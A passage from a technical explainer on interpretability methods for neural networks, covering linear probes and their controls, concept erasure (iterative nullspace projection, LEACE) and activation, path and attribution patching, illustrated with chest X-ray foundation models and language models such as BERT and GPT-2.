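| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but became far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo has learned.

There are two further reasons to keep the probe linear. An image classifier's final layer is a weighted sum, so it could in principle have used any direction a linear probe finds in the embedding. Logistic regression with this penalty also has a single best solution, so two teams with the same data and settings should get the same probe.

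### Controls

A random-label control tests whether the probe can score well without the property. X-rays have no equivalent of recurring words, so the random labels have to be assigned by something else that recurs, such as the patient, scanner or hospital. If each patient gets a random label and the probe predicts it above chance on the test X-rays, some patients are probably in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the control in this way for language models. Its probes might have relied on a hidden state's position in the text, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label.

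Random labels are an imperfect test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control gives each word only one tag, which turns the task into pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on an untrained model and found that accuracy dropped substantially, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Taking that score into account can therefore change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

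Even layers with random weights can make an image easier to classify. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. A claim about what a network has *learned* therefore needs a comparison with an untrained copy. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) made this comparison using probes that predicted whether a kidney was abnormal. The best layer of SuPreM, an encoder pretrained on abdominal CT, reached an AUROC of 0.605. VoCo, another pretrained encoder, peaked at 0.556, hardly better than the untrained network's 0.544.

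Comparing a medical network with one trained on everyday photographs shows what training on medical images added. RAD-DINO was trained on X-rays and DINOv2 on everyday photographs, but they have the same architecture, embedding size and type of training. On the NIH X-rays, Muthyala and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.900 for an enlarged heart with RAD-DINO and 0.818 with DINOv2. For lung lesions, the figures were 0.782 and 0.703. Training on X-rays helped, but a probe could read much of this information from a network trained without them.

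A logistic regression on a shrunken copy of the X-ray shows how well a probe could predict the property without the network. A regression on the hospital, the patient's age or the presence of a drain shows whether the probe might be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, for example, a pneumonia probe could have scored well by detecting only the hospital.

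Kale and Bajwa ran into this problem with chest drains. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain, and some were taken after the drain had removed the air. Their probe of Lingshu, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL, had an AUROC of 0.786 with all the positive X-rays and 0.598 with only those that showed no drain. That second group had only 92 X-rays, which a model had selected. Kale and Bajwa therefore turned to SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, and got 0.851, which they treat as decisive. The outlines rule out positive X-rays taken after the air had gone, but a patient can have both a pneumothorax and a drain, so the probe could still have relied partly on drains. Splitting the SIIM-ACR results by drain would help, as *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) does for small pneumothoraces.

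If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, the layer may contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the two on small sequence models. The nonlinear probe scored 0.969 against the linear probe's 0.961 in one case and 0.525 against 0.560 in another, so the linear probe missed little that the nonlinear one could detect. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, trained three classifiers on embeddings from a frozen chest X-ray model: a linear one and two networks with three and five hidden layers. All three consistently did worse than a DenseNet-121 trained on the same X-rays, so the extra layers did not make up for whatever the embedding lacked.

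### Small lesions that disappear in pooling

Muthyala and colleagues found that the whole-image embeddings they tested did worse on small lesions than on large ones. This could be simply because small lesions are hard to see, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a signal they controlled. They blurred a square of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels in X-rays of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, then trained probes to distinguish the blurred X-rays from untouched ones.

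Probes on the CLS tokens of four models, and on the equivalent whole-image summary of a fifth that has no CLS token, scored between 0.500 and 0.503, which is chance. Probes did detect larger changes. With a 64 × 64 square of vertical motion blur on the NIH X-rays, the AUROC was 0.537 for RAD-DINO and 0.726 for DINOv3, a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

The pixel baseline was most useful for a faint 32 × 32 grid that imitates the fine scarring of lung fibrosis. A logistic regression on the pixels around the grid's known location detected it almost perfectly, while probes on the CLS tokens scored between 0.500 and 0.527. The signal was therefore in the image but not linearly readable from the embedding.

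Muthyala and colleagues attribute the loss to the step that combines the patch tokens into one vector. If that step is a plain average over $N$ tokens, and a lesion changes one token by $\delta$, then the embedding changes by only

$$\frac{\delta}{N}$$

For RAD-DINO, $N$ is 1,369, so averaging shrinks the lesion's effect by that factor, while differences that affect the whole chest, such as body size, stay as large as before. The CLS token uses learned attention weights instead of equal ones, but it has the same problem unless some attention head gives the lesion's patch extra weight.

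To test this, they averaged only the tokens that overlapped the altered spot. The AUROC rose to about 1.0, even for the 4-pixel blur. The 4-pixel result is hard to believe, because a convolutional network trained on the pixels around the same spot reached only 0.685. They also don't specify which tokens they averaged in the untouched X-rays. If they averaged a different number, the probe could have separated the two groups by that alone. When they repeated the experiment at each model's own input resolution, neither method could detect a 4-pixel change. For changes of 16 and 32 pixels, the AUROC was 0.692 to 0.994 with local tokens and 0.505 to 0.895 with the CLS token. Local tokens still had a clear advantage, but their detection was no longer near-perfect throughout.

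The test on real lesions is better designed. The positive examples were regions that radiologists boxed, and the negatives were random regions of the same area from X-rays without that type of lesion.

| Model and lesion | CLS token | Average of all patch tokens | Average of tokens over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, calcification | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.946 |
| RAD-DINO, nodule | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.964 |
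| RAD-DINO, mass | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.991 |
| DINOv2, calcification | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.928 |
| DINOv2, nodule | 0.724 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2, mass | 0.562 | 0.680 | 0.948 |

Replacing the CLS token with an average of all the tokens helped DINOv2 and mostly hurt RAD-DINO. Only probing the local tokens, those from the lesion's region, helped both. Some of that gain may be unrelated to lesions. If some of the random regions fell on a shoulder or the abdomen, the probe could have scored well by recognising lung. Drawing the negatives from the same part of the chest would settle this. The effect of lesion size is better evidence for dilution. In the ten combinations of model and lesion type where the CLS token did worse on small lesions, the average gap between large and small lesions was 0.108 with the CLS token and −0.013 with the local tokens.

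### Sex, age and race from 480 X-rays

A probe can also show that a network encodes something doctors don't see. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested this with CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports without disease labels. They selected 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, froze the model, and fitted a logistic regression to its second-to-last layer. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged the same X-rays without any other information about the patients.

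The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only slightly better than chance.

The reported intervals are very narrow, for example 0.77 to 0.78 for Black patients. With 120 Black patients and 360 others, the usual sampling error for an AUROC of 0.78 would be about 0.05 in either direction, which would still leave the result far above chance.

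The comparison with the radiologists favours the probe. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training on the task. They also had to choose one label per attribute, and a forced choice usually produces a lower AUROC than a graded estimate from the same reader. Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero without a trained probe, by comparing each X-ray with sentences such as "The patient's gender is male". The AUROC was lower than the probe's, though still above chance for most groups. The experiment is good evidence that CheXzero encodes race, but it doesn't establish that a radiologist with the same training couldn't learn to see race in an X-ray, or that the model's diagnoses depend on it.

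### Age, sex and the thickness of the heart wall

Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to detect severe left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber that doctors normally diagnose by ultrasound. They trained the classifiers on 11,190 chest X-rays, half from patients with the condition, and reached AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.816 respectively. They then measured how much information several layers contained about five attributes that the classifiers had not been given: age, sex, the thickness of two parts of the heart wall, and the chamber's inner diameter.

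They did not use a linear probe. Their method, Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), trains a small network $T$ to give high scores to real pairs of activations $f$ and attribute $a$, and low scores to shuffled pairs. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(F;A) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(f,a)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(f,a)}\big]$$

MINE can detect nonlinear relationships and needs no cut-off for a continuous attribute such as age. But $T$ has two hidden layers, so, as with any flexible probe, it may be unclear how much $T$ itself contributes to the result.

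In both classifiers, the estimates were highest for age, followed by sex, the two wall thicknesses and the diameter. Pal and colleagues consider this order clinically sensible, because the diagnostic thresholds depend on age and sex, and the wall thickness defines the disease. However, the mutual information for a binary attribute such as sex cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while for age in years it can be several times higher. Age could therefore come first even if the network encoded sex perfectly and age only roughly.

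The transformer's results also can't show what it learned from the hypertrophy labels. Pal and colleagues froze its encoder and trained only a small classifier on top, so its layers would have given the same estimates before training. The ResNet-18 did change during training, but they did not report a comparison with the network before training.

In both networks, the MINE estimates for most attributes rose with depth. The total information in the full layers cannot have grown, because of the data processing inequality. Either MINE could extract the information more easily from later layers, or the features taken from earlier layers left some of it out, so in practice MINE also measured how accessible the information was.

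### What follows when a probe succeeds

If a probe for drains works well on new patients and beats the controls, the layer encodes drains in a linearly readable form, at least for patients like those in the test. This is a useful warning for people who reuse a foundation model, because a new final layer trained on those activations could rely on drains without their intending it.

A successful probe does not show that the existing model uses the information. The probe's weights are new, and the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. Kale and Bajwa report that Qwen2.5-VL and the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax on SIIM-ACR. Yet probes on the activations from which the models produced that answer had AUROCs of 0.716 and 0.746. *MedProb* (2026) reports a similar gap on medical questions. Probes on the last ten layers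 of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 82% accuracy on one set of pathology questions, while the model's direct answers were 62% accurate.

Kale and Bajwa describe the pneumothorax as "represented internally but suppressed at the output". "Represented internally" is justified, but "suppressed" suggests that something in the model blocks a correct answer. The probe would give the same result if the model had never learned to connect this information with the word "yes". They do acknowledge that decoding a finding doesn't show that the model uses it.

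### What follows when a probe fails

A layer can contain information that a linear probe fails to detect. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either +1 or −1, and a drain is present exactly when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet their product, which a later layer could compute, identifies the drain perfectly.

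A linear probe can also miss linearly readable information because it has too few training examples. In Kale and Bajwa's NIH data, the last-layer probe for Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.545. The model's own score for "yes" relative to "no", computed from the same activations, ranked the X-rays slightly better, at 0.586. The same was true of HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu. The probe had to estimate its weights from a small set of X-rays, unlike the readout already in the model.

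The kidney study's results are ambiguous in a different way. The best probe on the frozen SuPreM encoder had an AUROC of 0.605, while the fine-tuned model reached 0.840. The frozen layers may have contained the missing information in a nonlinear form, or they may have lost it, in which case fine-tuning trained the encoder to preserve it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the fine-tuned model also received an outline of the kidneys and lesions as an extra input.

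Low probe accuracy can also be mistaken for an absence of information. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, conclude that a compressed layer in a language model discards each word's position, because a probe identified the correct one of 16 positions only 21.7% of the time. Chance is 6.25%, so the layer still contains some information about position.

A failed probe supports only the narrower claim that a linear classifier trained on these activations, with about this much data, will not detect the property. This is the relevant claim for a hospital that plans to build a nodule detector from a frozen model's CLS token and a linear classifier, and it can be enough reason to use the patch tokens instead.

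## The view that only an intervention shows what a network uses

Some researchers argue that no probe, however accurate, can show whether the effusion classifier uses the drain information in its embedding. If the classifier uses that information, changing it should change the output, so testing this requires changing the information and running the model again.

A little algebra shows why. The classifier's score is $z = w \cdot h + b$. Suppose a probe detects drains along the direction $d$, so that X-rays with a drain have a larger $d \cdot h$. Moving an embedding by an amount $c$ along $d$ changes the score by

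$$c\,(w \cdot d)$$

If $w \cdot d = 0$, the score stays the same however large $c$ is, so the classifier doesn't use that direction. A probe could still be perfectly accurate, because its accuracy depends on how well $d \cdot h$ separates the two groups of X-rays.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying the inside of a network into those that observe and those that intervene. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) says that observational methods show what a model represents and interventions show what it uses.

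Interventions are also easier to interpret in a network than in a patient. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that nobody can observe the same person with and without a drug, so medical trials have to compare groups. But a researcher can run a network on the same X-ray with and without an intervention, so the intervention is the only difference between the two runs.

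Editing the image, as in the left–right marker swap, is also an intervention. But some properties, such as age, are hard to edit without changing much else, and an edited image doesn't show where in the network the information matters. Changing the activations can help with both problems.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes from the activations the directions from which a linear probe can predict a property. Suppose these directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and that the columns are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others). The matrix that removes them is

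$$P = I - DD^{T}$$

Here $D^T h$ measures how far the activations $h$ extend along each direction, $DD^T h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along them, and $Ph$ is what remains. For example, with one direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and activations $h = (3, 1)$, we have $d \cdot h = 2.6$, so

$$Ph = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$$

The result has no component along $d$, so a probe whose weights point along $d$ now gives every X-ray the same score.

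The obvious direction to remove is the probe's own weight vector. However, a new probe trained on what remains often still works, because other directions carry some of the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project its weights out of the activations.
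3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common class.

They tried this on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-biased and female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network could still sort them with 85.0% accuracy, which means much of the information remained in a nonlinear form.

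Each round also removes any other information that lies along the same direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. Some linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different mean activations. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean activations, so if X-rays with and without drains have the same mean, every linear probe gives the two groups the same average score. Under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, such a probe can't do better than a constant guess.

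LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} Q\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the activations. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, $Q$ picks out the part of the rescaled activations correlated with the property, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from $h$. For a yes-or-no property such as "drain present", it removes a single direction. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360.

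LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. This limit matters more in the middle of a network, where nonlinear layers follow, than at the embedding, where only a weighted sum follows. The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic regression fitted to those same data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. That check is therefore uninformative, and erasure has to be checked on new patients.

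### Erasing grammar from a language model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) give the best evidence that a model can encode something without using it. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the last layer by iterative projection, passed the result to the original output layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

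| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction much more than removing random directions did, so BERT's output layer seems to use that information.

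The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing dimensions at random was nearly as harmful.

The result for phrases comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is still tiny for something so easy to probe, but it is not zero. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which erasure at the last layer cannot test.

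*LEACE* repeated the experiment at each layer of BERT with the more precise eraser. Erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be a poor guide to where the information matters.

Erasing a property at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can make it linearly readable again if it has survived in a nonlinear form. *LEACE* therefore also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations already scrubbed at the earlier layers. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA-7B language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older eraser that gives the same guarantee but makes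 larger changes to the activations, raised the error to 3.24. The extra damage presumably came from losing other useful information, so the size of an erasure effect depends on the eraser as well as the model.

### A fixed model and a retrained head

After erasing a property, a researcher can either keep the model's final layer or train a new one. The two experiments test different things, as *LEACE* shows with a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and its gender gap, which summarises the difference between the shares of men and women it classifies correctly within each profession.

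| | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings, original classifier | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, original classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, retrained classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row shows that the original classifier used linearly readable gender information, because the gap fell by more than half when only that information changed. In the third row, retraining the classifier without this information brought back about two thirds of the lost gap, even though the overall means for men and women were still equal. This can happen because, as Ravfogel and colleagues describe, erasure can hide gender across a whole dataset while leaving it readable within a single profession, such as nursing.

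For the effusion classifier, suppose that erasing drains lowers the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80 with the original final layer, and that retraining this layer brings it back to 0.94. The drop shows that the original model used drain information, and the recovery shows that a classifier can detect effusion without it. We would expect this pattern from a shortcut, which a model uses but does not need. A team that reported only the 0.94 might wrongly conclude that the original model never used drain information.

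Retraining is still the right experiment for a team that wants to build a new classifier from a foundation model.

### Drains that go with fluid

Erasure can also make a model appear to use a property it ignores. Suppose half the X-rays show a drain, and fluid is visible in 80% of the X-rays with a drain and 20% of those without. The embedding has only two numbers, $f$ and $g$, where $f$ is 1 if there is fluid and $g$ is 1 if there is a drain. The classifier's score depends only on $f$.

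LEACE has to give the two groups the same mean. The mean of $f$ is 0.8 with a drain and 0.2 without, so the eraser changes $f$ as well as $g$:

$$f' = f - 0.6\,(g - 0.5), \qquad g' = 0.5$$

An X-ray with both fluid and a drain now has $f' = 0.7$ instead of 1. Its effusion score falls, although the classifier never used $g$. Among patients with fluid, $f'$ is 0.7 with a drain and 1.3 without, so the fluid coordinate now encodes whether a drain is present.

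He and colleagues prove more generally that if a property is associated with the diagnosis, no eraser can hide it from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis without also removing all linear information about the diagnosis. They also confirm on real chest X-rays that LEACE can leave chest tubes detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

In the example, the problem would be solved if the eraser were fitted on X-rays in which fluid is equally common with and without a drain. The coefficient 0.6 would become zero, so $f$ would not change. An erasure experiment on a medical model is therefore much more convincing if its fitting data are balanced in this way.

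### From drug trials to language models

Erasure removes a property from a whole layer and requires many labelled examples, whereas activation patching changes one chosen component at a time and can start from a single pair of inputs.

Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a treatment works. For example, a drug might give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches might then affect the disease. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the text, and the intermediate variable is an attention head or a single activation.

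One of their texts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept the word "nurse" and set the component to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the component at its original value. In a related test, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as large an effect as changing all of them.

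Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar method, causal tracing, to look for where a larger GPT-2 recalls facts. For instance, the model should answer "Seattle" when given a text about the Space Needle. They added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer, and then restored one clean activation at a time.

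Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. At this token, the effect of MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

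### Patching a pair of X-rays

The same procedure works for the vision transformer version of the effusion classifier. It needs two matched inputs, such as an X-ray with fluid and an edited copy without it.

1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the X-ray with fluid and save the activations. The logit for effusion (the score $z$, in log-odds) is 2.0.
2. *Corrupted run.* Run the model on the X-ray without fluid. The logit is −1.0.
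3. *Patched run.* Run the model on the X-ray without fluid again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run. Let the later layers run as usual. The logit is 1.1.
4. Repeat the third step for every other head.

The usual summary is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.1 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.1}{3.0} = 0.70$$

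Recovery is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it completely restores the clean logit. It can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched logit of −1.6 would give −0.2, meaning the head's clean output pushed the model further from effusion. If the clean and corrupted logits differ only slightly, the denominator is tiny and the ratio means little.

A high recovery can be trivial. Replacing the whole embedding always gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the final layer receives no other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that an activation saved from the clean run already reflects every clean activation before it. Restoring one late component can therefore restore the output even if most of the relevant computation happened in earlier components.

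### Restoring and disrupting

One can also do the reverse, running the model on the X-ray with fluid and inserting an activation from the X-ray without fluid. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this disrupting version tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, while the restoring version tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

The two can give very different answers. Suppose that disrupting the head from the example lowers the logit from 2.0 to only 1.4. That is 20% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, even though restoring the same head recovered 70% of it. Perhaps another head can supply the same evidence. If the model instead needed two heads together, disrupting either one would do serious damage while restoring either alone would do little. (Interactions and redundancy of this kind are one of the main reasons that some researchers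 want more than a patching effect.)

Some published patching scores measure recovery and others measure disruption, so a reader needs to know the direction before comparing two of them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the recovery formula above to probabilities and multiplies the result by 100. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for models that score text. The library's patches disrupt by default, and a score of 1.0 means that the patch completely removed the model's preference between two texts.

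### What the corrupted input changes

Patching can find only components that carry a difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the text "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, but using an Italian version of the original text instead shows where it processes the language and may miss where it recalls the fact.

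The same is true of X-rays. If the clean and corrupted X-rays come from two patients, they will also differ in the patient's age and body size, and perhaps in the scanner used. An attention head that carries information about any of these could show some recovery. If the X-rays differ only in the fluid, the result is much easier to interpret.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed how much the choice matters by repeating the experiment on factual recall with 145 pairs of texts. They compared Meng and colleagues' random noise with swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak at the MLPs around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

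Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any the model normally encounters, and therefore disrupts more than the information of interest, so they recommend swapping instead. They don't dismiss the noise results, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. But their comparison makes Meng and colleagues' conclusion about the middle layers less secure, because so much of the pattern depends on the type of corruption.

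### Logits, probabilities and decisions

In the effusion example, the recovery was 0.70 in logits. It is 0.79 in probabilities, which are 0.881 for the clean run, 0.269 for the corrupted run and 0.750 for the patched run. If the hospital counts any probability above 0.5 as positive, the patch restores the decision completely, so the recovery is 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits for exploratory work, or the difference between two logits when the model chooses between two answers. Probability is a worse measure because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. A yes-or-no measure is even worse, because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold.

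Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested a language model with two such attention heads. When they patched with swapped words, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

Recovery measured in logits can also mislead. If a patch disrupts the effusion model and leaves it undecided, with a logit of 0, the recovery would be 1.0/3.0, or 0.33, even though the patch restored no information about fluid. Patching in activations from unrelated X-rays would show how much of a head's recovery could come from such disruption.

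### Ablation

Ablation is a simpler intervention than patching and doesn't need a second input. Researchers set a component's activation to zero or to an average and measure the change in output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 study that zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little.

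Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching over ablation. Ablation removes everything a component carries, so a fall in the effusion score would not show whether the head had carried information about fluid, the patient's position, or something the model needs for every X-ray.

Zero is also an arbitrary value. If a head's output is normally around 5, later layers may depend on that, and setting it to 0 could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Replacing the output with its average over many X-rays avoids some of this disruption, because it removes only what varies between patients.

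### Tracing a route through the network

Ordinary patching shows that a component affects the output, but not by which route. Path patching isolates a route by changing the component's activation only in the input to one chosen later component, leaving the other routes unchanged. If attention head A affects the output, path patching can show whether it does so directly or through head B.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how a small version of GPT-2 continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

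They worked backwards from the output, first using path patching to find the heads that directly raised the logit of the right name. The three main ones copied whichever name they attended to. They then looked for the heads that controlled where these three attended, and found four that steered them away from the repeated name, John. Earlier heads detected the repetition. The circuit contained 26 attention heads in total.

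The circuit explains far more than a probe could. A probe might show that a layer encodes the repeated name, while the circuit shows which heads detect it and how the information changes the answer. Finding the circuit took a lot of work, though. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time in the same model, they detected at most one of the three name-copying heads, whichever metric they used. They concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection had both been necessary.

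### Approximating patches with gradients

A vision transformer such as RAD-DINO has 144 heads and 1,370 tokens, so patching every combination of head and token separately takes 197,280 runs for each pair of X-rays. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass.

Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of an activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make to it. The exact effect and its estimate are

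$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient is the same kind that a gradient saliency map uses, but taken with respect to an activation instead of pixels. Multiplying it by $\delta$ accounts for how much that activation differs between the two inputs.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3, the gradient at $a = 1$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 2, so the estimate is 4, but the true change is 8.

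Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study this error. Its leading term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the example, this is exactly the missing 4. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1, as here, means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

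They found that most of the error comes from nonlinearities in the layers after the patch, which earlier corrections had largely ignored. Adding the term above requires about one more backward pass. A version that moves from $a$ to $a + \delta$ in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter language model. For a medical model, a sensible compromise would be to screen all components with the gradient, correct the estimates with high reliability scores, then patch the most important components exactly.

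### What a recovery of 0.70 establishes

In the effusion example, the recovery of 0.70 shows that, for this pair of X-rays, restoring this head's output in the corrupted run is enough to restore 70% of the difference in the logit. If the average recovery over 500 pairs is also 0.70, the claim holds on average for those pairs and, if they are a representative sample, for similar patients.

This is a causal claim about the fixed model, which no probe result can support on its own. It is also limited, because other heads might restore just as much and the model might work without this one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't show what happens on inputs unlike those in the experiment.

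The number also doesn't show what information the head carries. Suppose the clean X-ray shows fluid and a drain, and the corrupted one shows neither. A head that carries only the drain could reach 0.70 if the classifier relies on drains. One could test this by patching the same head with a second pair of X-rays that both show the fluid, but only one of which shows the drain. If the drain changes the model's output and the head restores much of that change, the head carries information about the drain that the model uses.

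## The view that a patching effect falls short of a mechanism

A recovery of 0.70 means that restoring one attention head can bring back most of the effusion score. Sceptics accept this but doubt that it tells us how the model computes its answer from the pixels. An account of the mechanism should predict what happens when several components change together, and we often can't predict that from effects measured one head at a time. Most of the evidence comes from language models, especially the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, because researchers have mapped it unusually thoroughly.

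### Two heads that back each other up or need each other

Suppose two heads in the effusion classifier, A and B, carry all its information about fluid. The logit is 2.0 on the clean X-ray and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Let $m(A)$ be the logit when only A has its clean output, $m(B)$ the logit when only B does, and $m(AB)$ the logit when both do.

| | $m(\text{neither})$ | $m(A)$ | $m(B)$ | $m(AB)$ | Interaction |
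|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| The model needs both | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Each adds its own share | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

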